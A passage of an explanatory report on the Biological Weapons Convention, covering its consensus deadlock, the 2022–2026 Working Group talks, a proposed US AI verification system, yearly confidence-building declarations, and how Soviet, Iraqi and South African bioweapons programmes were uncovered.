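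Russia called the second meeting in 2022, about six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, alleging that the United States was paying for military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories worked on public health, with American help to keep dangerous germs secure. Most of the delegations that spoke in September sided with them. However, the final report needed the agreement of everyone present, including Russia, so it recorded only that the parties had not reached consensus. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's claims about the laboratories as years of disinformation.

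In October 2022 Russia took the same allegations to the Security Council, in the only complaint any state has made under Article VI. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no country had held a veto.

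That vote decided whether the Council would investigate without establishing whether the accusation was true. That may not matter much here, since Russia persuaded almost nobody. It would matter if a state brought strong evidence against Russia, which could veto an investigation.

Neither procedure has ever produced a finding for or against anyone, but both have given angry governments a way to pursue a dispute without leaving the treaty. Cuba, Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all still parties.

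### One objection is enough

The Convention's meetings decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no delegation objects. This helps protect the existing ban. In the 1990s, for example, Russia could not get its numerical limits on germs adopted over the objections of others. But the rule also lets one government block almost any improvement.

The parties have sometimes found ways to keep working despite disagreement. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work, so it passed the task to the following year's meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. The 2022 review conference set up a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said that this had broken a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda.

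The group has seven subjects:

- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other domestic measures
- help for states endangered by a breach
- organisation and money

The review conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one to advise the parties on new science and the other to support the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. The conference allowed the group 15 working days a year until the end of 2026, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

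Many governments wanted to set up the two mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025. Russia blocked this in December 2024 with an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a joint paper, but the consensus rule meant they could not outvote Russia.

The yearly meetings also stalled, and those of 2023 and 2024 held no substantive discussion. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside three days for the December 2025 meeting, including time for a general debate and a report on the Working Group, but the meeting lasted only one. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years. The chair suspended the meeting for 90 minutes,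 then announced that it would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none openly supported Russia. Delegations submitted their prepared statements in writing, and the meeting closed after setting the dates for 2026.

The Working Group has moved faster. In February 2026 its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, estimated that delegates had provisionally agreed on about 75 per cent of a draft report, up from 60 per cent at the start of the week. By the end of the August session the figure was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because no government has to stand by any of the parts it accepted unless delegates adopt the whole report.

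The remaining disagreements are also among the oldest. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, singles out export controls, which had already divided the protocol talks in the 1990s. Delegates also disagree about whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus, and whether the yearly meetings should be able to make decisions or leave them all to the review conferences.

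Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions. His daily accounts suggest that the United States has too, at least on some points. In August it was the only delegation to hold out against a compromise on balancing the science experts by region and sex. It also resisted letting non-parties, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation, though every other speaker on the subject wanted a wider pool of donors.

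The parties agree that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another open-ended group to work on verification, but they disagree about what the group should aim for. Some say that only legally binding measures can verify anything, while others would mix binding and voluntary ones. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that in February the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, so that the system would also check whether rich countries were sharing their technology.

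The Working Group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the delegates in a video message that the Convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The draft would create the science body and the cooperation mechanism, but it would provide only for more talks on verification.

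Meyer has warned that if the 2027 conference merely starts a new process, some of the decisions may have to wait for the next conference in 2032. Bencini told the August session that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", and that nobody would repeat the work. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum, perhaps one built on the Geneva Protocol, would work better. Failure would leave the 1972 ban unchanged, but it would be the second time in 25 years that a long negotiation to strengthen the ban had failed.

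### Trump's AI verification system

The United States had rejected the 2001 protocol, but on 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Trump did not explain how the system would work, nor did any other official in the following weeks. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament. The White House and the State Department published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no working paper on it to the December meetings in Geneva.

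Instead, the delegation held a lunchtime event on 15 December, the only day the parties met. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not connect it to AI. The Trench's author, who attended, reports that the speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone could make such a system reliable.

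Little seems to have happened since. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues wrote that AI verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion, and Guthrie does not mention the American plan in his reports on the February and August sessions.

Even a detailed plan would have run into the same difficulties. Software can compare thousands of declarations, scientific papers and satellite images, and it might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. But Smith and colleagues point out that such data are incomplete and easy to misread. The Convention also has no body that could assess what the software flagged, hear the accused state's answer and decide what to do next. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, reaches much the same conclusion. AI could help the parties use the information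 they already share, but they would still have to agree to a verification system.

Fluegel thought the technical doubts were sound but beside the point. He saw the speech as a political opening because a president had shown interest in a treaty that Washington had long been reluctant to engage with, and he urged other governments to act on it quickly. In early December 2025 he warned that the chance was already being lost. The American position in 2026 partly supports his view, because arguing about which articles to verify is at least a way of taking part. But in August the United States was also questioning the words "legally binding" in the draft, much as one would have expected before the speech.

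### Staying in and obeying

Guthrie writes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and that the Convention "has had a major part to play in this success". Guterres made a similar claim in his message. They may be right, but the number of parties and the fact that meetings have continued cannot prove it.

Some members may be breaching the Convention now. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) describes Russia and North Korea as known to have active offensive programmes. Both are parties to the Convention. Russia denies the charge, and its delegation is among the most active in Geneva.

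A government with a secret programme has good reason to remain a member. To withdraw, it would have to give three months' notice and explain itself to the Security Council, and this would draw attention to the programme. If it stays, it pays a small share of a small budget and faces no inspections. The absence of withdrawals is therefore to be expected whether or not members are keeping their promise.

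## What do the yearly declarations tell other states?

Membership alone reveals little about a state's laboratories, so the parties have agreed to exchange yearly declarations. By 15 April each year, each party should submit forms describing its relevant biological work during the previous calendar year. These forms, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, are the only formal tool the parties have for showing one another what they are doing.

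The parties created the measures at their second review conference in 1986, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to encourage cooperation in peaceful biology. Government experts designed the forms in 1987, and states began filing that year. The 1991 review conference expanded the subjects from four to eight. In 2011 the parties dropped a form on promoting contacts between scientists and made small changes to some others. They have not revised the forms since.

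### What a state reports

| Form | What the state reports | Covered since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, especially those with the highest containment | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease, or of illness caused by toxins | 1986 |
| C | Its policy on publishing research and sharing knowledge | 1986 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures | 1991 |
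| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine plants | 1991 |

High-containment laboratories can handle the most dangerous germs, so a list of them shows other states where the riskiest work could happen. The biodefence form bears most directly on the central question under Article I, because an offensive programme can pass for a defensive one. Vaccine plants matter because they can grow microbes in bulk. Outbreak reports matter because an unusual outbreak may be the only outward sign of an accident at a weapons laboratory. States report programmes going back to 1946 on Form F, since a country that once made biological weapons may still have people who know how to make them. A state with nothing to add can use the cover sheet to tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form.

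Some of the 53 diplomats and experts whom Shearer and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* thought the forms were out of date. A return may leave out laboratories below the top level of containment, even though scientists can do high-risk work in them. Floor space and staff numbers are less informative than they were when dangerous work needed large-scale production. Anyone can now find outbreak reports and scientific papers online, often well before the returns arrive.

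Adding questions could make this worse. A country with a large research sector would struggle to list every laboratory below the top level, and several interviewees warned that fewer states would submit declarations if they took more work.

The best-known proposal for new questions comes from Russia, which wants states to report military biological work they carry out in other countries, as well as plants that make animal vaccines. Russia had repeatedly accused the United States in 2022 of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and several interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated. One wanted the information but could not take the proposal seriously, because of the apparent motive and the risk that someone might use the answers for disinformation.

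### Who files, and who can read it

Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties filed declarations in any year. In 2023, 106 parties filed, and in 2024 a record 113 did, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Those 113 were 60 per cent of the 187 parties at the end of 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties (57 per cent) had filed, and the Implementation Support Unit predicted another record in its background document for the Middle East conference.

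Far fewer states file regularly. Daniel Feakes, the head of the unit, told the Working Group in August 2025 that 63 parties, a third of the total, had filed in every one of the past six years. Another 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. According to the United Nations transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), he said the improvement was mainly because donors had paid for more outreach. Since 2022 the unit had run 55 training events for 1,888 people. He warned that the gains could disappear if the donations stopped.

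The parties have never settled whether they have to file the declarations. In 1986 they described the measures as "politically binding", which some governments read as an obligation and others as encouragement. Many also find the declarations difficult to prepare. A foreign ministry official may have no legal power to make other ministries answer, and often handles reports for several other treaties. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan told the Working Group the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not political will.

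A state's first declaration takes the most effort, because later ones can start from the previous year's answers. Japan has therefore encouraged newcomers to begin with a single form and add others over time. Shearer and colleagues found that 128 parties had filed at least once by 2020, and that 88 of them had filed in at least half of the years after their first declaration.

A missing return is thus weak evidence of anything. A government might not file because it is hiding a weapons programme or because the one official responsible is overworked. If nearly every state filed every year, a missing return would give the others a reason to ask questions. Several delegations have supported making the returns mandatory, which would help even if the forms stayed the same.

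Any party can read all the returns, but the public can read only those that governments choose to release. When Shearer and colleagues counted, 104 returns had been submitted for 2023, and 31 of them were public. By mid-August 2025 the public share had risen to 35 per cent of 102 returns. That is about 36 returns, from fewer than one party in five. Some of the secrecy may be accidental. Interviewees suggested that certain governments had restricted their returns years ago and never reconsidered, or did not know that their returns were restricted. Some governments also publish similar or more sensitive details in their reports on health security.

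### Who reads the returns?

Most of the officials who prepare returns seem to pay little attention to those of other countries. At a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, the Implementation Support Unit asked national contact points, the officials who coordinate this work, how often they read other countries' returns. Of the about 60 people who answered, 7 per cent regularly read them, 34 per cent sometimes did, 30 per cent hardly did and 29 per cent never did. They may not be the people who assess foreign weapons programmes, so intelligence services may read the returns more closely. Still, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns together, which the parties do not currently do.

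The Shearer study helps to explain why so few people read the declarations. The researchers held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024, with 38 members of national delegations and 15 independent experts. The interviewees came from 24 countries, and the researchers promised not to attribute comments to them. The researchers coded the interviews by theme to see which points came up most often and where delegates and independent experts differed.

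The sample over-represents governments that care about the forms. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and most of the states that took part had a long record of filing. Their criticisms of the forms are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

Many delegates who were asked about the value of the returns described benefits to their own countries. An official preparing a return has to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work and whom to contact there, which can reveal gaps in the country's laws. Interviewees also liked reading about other countries' laws and regulators, which gave them some idea of how those governments approached biosecurity. Poorer countries valued the returns as a way to find partners, and donors could use them to find countries that needed help. But a government could get most of these benefits without learning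 anything about a weapons programme.

Nobody has the job of analysing the declarations. The Implementation Support Unit may count them and pass them on, but it has neither the staff nor the mandate to assess their contents. Each government has to read them itself, and even rich ones read only some. They may look at those from neighbours, countries with similar capabilities, or states they already suspect.

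Language is another obstacle. A state can file in any of the six official languages of the United Nations, and nobody translates its return into the other five. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating the returns by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. The online system introduced in 2024 offers machine translation, but at launch it could translate only public returns because it relied on outside software.

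A state that finds something odd in another's declaration has no agreed procedure for asking about it except the formal consultations under Article V. A few delegations said they had raised questions privately with other governments. Others wanted a friendly way to ask questions but worried that anything resembling an audit would discourage states from filing declarations.

Shearer and colleagues conclude that the measures have "not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. Their interviewees were somewhat more positive, and generally thought the returns served their purpose despite large obstacles. The more negative view seems more accurate for most pairs of countries, since a return can hardly reassure a government that has never opened it. It may still make the state that submitted it a little more careful, because a rival could read it.

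The Working Group has considered asking the unit to compile factual information from the returns. Switzerland hoped this would let governments track trends. Iran wanted to make sure that the unit would not use open sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. Under that restriction, the unit could compare a state's return with its earlier ones but not with independent evidence, so it would miss any falsehood that the state repeated every year.

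### What Russia declared

Form F is the only form on which a state may have to admit that it has made biological weapons. Russia's record shows how far such an admission can go.

Russia told the Working Group in August 2025 that it had submitted a declaration every year since 1987 and that it volunteered more information than the forms required. For the first five of those years, the Soviet Union submitted the declarations while secretly running a large offensive programme. Its declarations did not reveal the programme, and the forms at the time had no section on biodefence or past weapons work.

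In 1992, the first year in which states filled in Form F, Russia acknowledged that the Soviet offensive programme had lasted from 1946 to March 1992. By Russia's account, the programme had continued for 17 years after the Convention came into force, and through five rounds of yearly declarations meant to reduce suspicion.

A senior Soviet scientist had described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and the American and British governments had been pressing Moscow about it since, so Form F did not uncover it. Once a new Russian government was willing to admit the programme, it put part of the truth in writing on the form.

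Russia disclosed only part of the truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme in its 1992 declaration. In the mid-1990s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that this declaration had been incomplete and in some respects misleading, and that those of 1993 and 1994 had added nothing new. The State Department has since complained, in its annual reports on arms-control compliance, that Russia's declarations do not adequately document whether it destroyed what was left of the programme or turned it to peaceful purposes, as Article II requires. These judgements come from a rival government and rest partly on secret intelligence, but scientists who had worked in the Soviet programme also described a much larger effort than Russia had declared.

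Even so, the 1992 return still has some value. A Russian official who denied that the programme had ever existed would contradict a document his own government sent to the other parties. Those parties can also compare the return with accounts from defectors and former staff, and ask about anything missing. Russia does not have to answer, and has left the gaps open for more than 30 years while filing on time.

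### Visits by invitation

Some governments have tried to make their declarations more convincing through peer review, in which a state invites foreign experts to examine how it carries out the Convention. The review sometimes includes a visit to a laboratory. France ran a pilot exercise in 2013, and other countries have held their own. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money. Russia, which had accused the laboratory of weapons work, declined to take part.

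During Georgia's visit, the experts could see a disputed building for themselves and talk to the people who worked there, which they could not do through a form. But the government that had made the accusation stayed away, so the visit could do little to change its position. Hosts also decide which sites to open and when, so a state with a secret laboratory could hold an exemplary peer review at another site.

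Governments disagree about whether such visits help the Convention. Supporters see them as a way to test methods that inspectors might one day use, while opponents fear they will distract from negotiating legally binding verification. In February 2026 delegates could not agree whether the Working Group's report should list past proposals for changing the forms or for voluntary measures such as peer review. By the end of the August session they had provisionally accepted a compromise paragraph. According to CBW Events, Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider it.

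### The site that nobody lists

The declarations are most useful to a government that already has other information. If a state has described the same biodefence laboratory for ten years, other states know roughly what is normal there. They can notice when the laboratory's published research stops matching its stated purpose, or when satellite pictures show a new wing that the state didn't declare. Such a discrepancy doesn't prove a breach, since the official who filled in the form may have made a mistake or understood "biodefence" differently. But it gives other states a specific question to ask, and the declaration should help them find out which part of the government could answer it.

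A false return may also harm the state later. If a defector identifies a declared vaccine plant as a weapons laboratory, the state will find it harder to claim a misunderstanding. But the risk is small as long as few people read the returns and nobody has the job of following them up. A cheating government can reduce it further by leaving the laboratory out of its return.

A declaration cannot show that a state has left nothing out. A state can accurately describe 50 laboratories and still omit a fifty-first. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not learn some other way. The declarations therefore work best when a suspicion is mistaken, because an innocent government can clear it up by giving more detail.

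Feakes reminded delegates in 2025 that the parties had not designed the measures to assess compliance. Panama and Switzerland have suggested that some of the current forms could one day become the basis for binding declarations, like those planned in the 2001 protocol.

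## Who broke the ban, and how were they found out?

The Soviet Union left the largest known biological weapons programme in history out of its declarations. South Africa also worked on biological weapons while it was a party to the Convention, and Iraq did so after signing but before ratifying. The treaty's procedures uncovered none of the three programmes. Other governments learned about them through an accident, defectors, police work and postwar inspections.

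### The Soviet programme grows as the treaty is signed

The Soviet biological weapons programme began more than 40 years before the Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to a secret 1928 decree that ordered work on both attack and defence. Foreign governments knew little about it. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to answer germ weapons in kind, which the leadership considered a gross indiscretion. German intelligence officers learned more by questioning prisoners of war after the invasion of 1941, and they passed this information to the Americans when they were captured in 1945. Zilinskas thinks some of it was wrong but much was worthwhile.

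This first programme used germs found in nature. According to Zilinskas, Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a second one, which began in about 1972. It was meant to use the new field of genetic engineering to produce bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Soviet leaders were therefore planning to expand their programme while their diplomats were negotiating the ban, so it seems unlikely that they signed in good faith and only later decided to break it.

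Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of medicines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the whole complex. These worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. One branch of the research, code-named Ferment, targeted people, and another, Ekology, targeted animals and crops.

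Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later moved to the United States and became Ken Alibek. In 1998 he told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the programme. He also described stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Other researchers have doubted some of his figures, but nobody disputes that the programme was enormous. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the programme had antibiotic-resistant germs and sophisticated delivery systems, far beyond what any other known programme had. The smallpox work was especially cynical, since the Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated the disease.

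### Why Soviet leaders chose to cheat

The documents that would explain the decision are still secret. Most of what historians know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, and Zilinskas points out that even its managers lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made such decisions. Their accounts are better evidence about the laboratories than about the leaders' motives.

Many of them recalled hearing from their superiors that the United States was cheating too. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg calls Nixon's 1969 renunciation "highly unusual and unanticipated", and a suspicious government could easily have taken it for a trick. The United States had given up a whole class of weapon without asking for anything in return, and no Soviet inspector had watched it destroy the stocks. The Central Intelligence Agency's small illegal store, revealed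 in 1975, would have strengthened the suspicion. The Federal Bureau of Investigation may have strengthened it too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the bureau had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme.

Zilinskas also gives weight to reasons that had little to do with American behaviour. Soviet biology was backward, partly because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. Leading biologists who wanted to catch up chose to "play the military card", as Zilinskas puts it, using the promise of new weapons to get money for modern research. The armed forces gained new institutes and a larger budget. Once the programme existed, those who benefited from it had little reason to ask whether the Americans really had a programme of their own.

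If the Soviet government broke the ban mainly because it feared an American programme, inspections might have helped by showing that there was nothing to fear. Alibek's experience partly supports this. He toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and, according to his memoir *Biohazard*, came away convinced that the United States had no offensive programme. But he also recalled that military officials wanted the delegation to report the opposite. Inspections could not have reassured officials who needed the American threat to justify their own work.

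### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Official records show 66 deaths and about 30 survivors, according to *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009), a History.com article. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat, which was possible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. But the city also had a military microbiology facility that American analysts had long suspected of weapons work.

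News of the outbreak reached the West over the following months through Russian émigrés. American analysts quickly rejected the Soviet account, according to Wampler and Blanton's (2001) *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of National Security Archive documents. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, so the analysts thought the first victims had breathed in spores from the facility and later ones had eaten meat from infected cattle.

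By March 1980 the American agencies had agreed on most of this, as the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records. Following the wording of Article I, they argued that the number of victims implied the facility had held more of the germ than any peaceful purpose would require. All except the State Department concluded that there was a high probability of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department accepted that weapons stocks had been involved but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them. Keeping an old stock would also have broken the Convention, because Article II had required the Soviet Union to destroy it by the end of 1975.

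On 15 March the United States sent the assessment to its diplomats in Moscow and Geneva, where the parties were holding the Convention's first review conference. It asked for an explanation under Article V, and the Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat. The conference ended without a judgement. The United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

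The CIA had also asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised the Nixon administration, to examine the evidence. He came to think the Soviet explanation was plausible, and still thought so in 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their account in the United States. That year he published an essay on the dispute, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. It was printed with an appeal for both countries to open their newly declared biodefence laboratories to each other's scientists.

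Meselson could not test the Soviet account until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 and 1993 he and his colleagues went to the city, interviewed victims' families and worked out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Two local pathologists shared tissue samples and notes that they had hidden from the KGB, the Soviet security service.

*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team's paper in Science, settled the argument. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the team, which included Meselson, concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air, contrary to his earlier view.

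The American analysts had been right about the leak for more than a decade, but they could not prove it to people who did not already trust them. A single visit with access to patients and hospital records might have proved it in 1980. The dispute helped persuade the parties to include unusual outbreaks in the yearly declarations they agreed on in 1986.

### Two men who left

The accident pointed to one military site. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. He told British intelligence officers that the programme also included a network of supposedly civilian institutes, far larger than Western agencies had suspected. Alibek, who had held a more senior position, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme there.

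American and British leaders raised Pasechnik's information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. They had strong evidence that a depositary of the Convention was breaking it on a huge scale, but they did not complain to the Security Council. A complaint would have faced a Soviet veto and might have embarrassed Gorbachev while he was negotiating with them over Germany and nuclear weapons.

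Private pressure led Gorbachev's government to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything but could not hide the size of the buildings or rehearse every employee. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a scientist told David Kelly, a British member of the team, that the institute was working with smallpox virus, which it was not supposed to have. Senior staff quickly contradicted this. Although the hosts had months to prepare and chose what to show, the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. Pasechnik had told them what to look for.

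### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he acknowledged the Soviet programme, ordered an end to it, and told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. The same change of policy led to Russia's partial account on Form F.

In September 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on what became known as the trilateral process. Experts could visit non-military biological sites in one another's countries, and the three governments would work out rules for visits to military ones. Western teams went to several Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian experts then visited American and British sites, including facilities belonging to the drug company Pfizer.

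The three governments never agreed on the rules for military sites. Russia wanted strictly equal access and kept raising suspicions about past American work. Western governments mainly wanted to see the military laboratories at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg, which had been central to the Soviet programme. By the mid-1990s the process had lapsed, and no Western team had entered any of the three. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still finds considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia dismantled.

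These conditions were more favourable than a future inspectorate could normally expect. President Yeltsin had admitted Russia's breach, and his government needed Western help. Yet the armed forces that had run the programme still controlled the laboratories, and Yeltsin did not force them to give access.

Russia faced no penalty under the Convention. Its economic collapse damaged the programme more than diplomacy had, and the Congressional Research Service describes thousands of weapons scientists losing some or all of their work. The United States then paid for projects to keep those scientists, and their collections of germs, away from other governments. The aid was sensible, but it also meant that Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, received money because the largest known breach of the Convention had been exposed. According to Zilinskas, after Vladimir Putin became president, senior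 officials went back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991. It began serious work on biological weapons in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran, and by the time of the Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. As a signatory, it had only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so most of this work did not breach Article I. After ratifying, Iraq hid what remained of the programme, which was a clearer offence.

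After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council, acting outside the Convention, set up a Special Commission with the right to go anywhere in the country. The Commission still took four years to uncover the programme. Its inspectors visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, in 1991, but Iraq persuaded many people that the plant was meant to make animal feed. The breakthrough came from records showing purchases of microbe food that Iraq could not explain. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germs in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

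A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government assumed that he would talk, so it admitted filling the weapons and handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors had already exposed Iraq's main lie, and most of the rest came out after Kamel defected. The Special Commission destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

Iraq faced harsher consequences than the Soviet Union had. The Security Council had tied economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament, and they stayed in place until 2003. Because Iraq had lied for years, few governments believed it when it later said, truthfully, that it had no biological weapons left.

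South Africa became a party to the convention in 1975. In 1981 its apartheid government began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme that Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran through front companies. The biological side was small. Scientists at the Roodeplaat laboratory near Pretoria prepared poisons and germs for killing individual opponents of the government, not for use on a battlefield. This work needed so little space and material that an inspector visiting at random would have had almost no chance of finding it.

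American and British intelligence agencies learned enough for their governments to raise the programme privately with South Africa in 1994, the year apartheid ended. Most of what is publicly known came out by chance. In 1997 police arrested Basson for allegedly selling ecstasy and found trunks full of Project Coast documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating the crimes of apartheid, publicly questioned the scientists in 1998. A South African court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002. The government that had broken the ban no longer existed, and no state brought a case under the Convention.

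### Whom the United States accuses now

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) contains the fullest public accusations against current parties. U.S. law requires such a report every year, but the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, appears to be the latest. The department uses "violation" when the government has decided that one took place, and "compliance concern" when the government has reason for suspicion but is unsure of the facts or the law.

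| State | American judgement for 2024 | Main grounds given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation of Articles I and II; has an offensive programme | Russia absorbed the Soviet programme, is modernising its laboratories and has not shown that it destroyed what it inherited |
| North Korea | Violation of Articles I and II; has an offensive programme | A dedicated national programme and the ability to produce agents for military use |
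| China | Concern under Article I; not enough information to judge Article II | Military research on toxins, and no account of a past programme |
| Iran | Concern under Article I | Military-linked research on toxins and other dual-use work |

All four governments deny having biological weapons. Iran has described its work as "some defensive studies", and Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about biodefence. China has never declared an offensive programme, although the State Department believes it had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Convention in 1984, so if the department is right, China was in breach for at least its first few years as a member.

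People who repeat the accusations can mistake a concern for a finding. The State Department does not say that China has an offensive programme today. It goes further on Iran, judging that the government has not abandoned its intention to do research for offensive purposes. But it admits that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted work from work the Convention would forbid, and that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

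The finding against Russia has the most public evidence. Russia inherited a Soviet programme that Yeltsin admitted existed, has kept the military laboratories closed, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet work. The State Department also cites expensive renovations at Sergiyev Posad, once a Soviet centre for turning viruses into weapons. None of this proves that Russia is making weapons now, since a government might renovate and guard a biodefence laboratory in the same way. There is less public evidence against North Korea, mostly its technical abilities and a confident intelligence judgement. The country has not filed a declaration since an empty one in 1990.

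The evidence that might settle either case is presumably in the report's secret annexes. Outsiders have to trust the American government, which also assesses its own conduct and finds itself fully compliant. Its list of suspects has changed over time. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 the government named six states, including Cuba and Syria, as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, and that a senior official called checking compliance a "real challenge". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019), the 2018 edition covered only Russia, and the next one brought other countries back. Outsiders cannot tell how far these changes reflect what the countries were doing, new intelligence or decisions about what to publish.

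The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition as a whole for offering little evidence. The worst American error came in 2003, when the United States went to war partly over an Iraqi biological programme that no longer existed. One of the main sources for the claim was a defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ factories. Pasechnik and Alibek showed how valuable a defector can be, but without access to the sites a government may not be able to tell an honest defector from a liar.

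### The toxin in Navalny's death

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in a prison colony in February 2024. His widow, Yulia Navalnaya, said in September 2025 that laboratories had found evidence of poisoning in samples smuggled out of Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2026). On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their own laboratories had conclusively found epibatidine, a poison that occurs naturally in some South American frogs.

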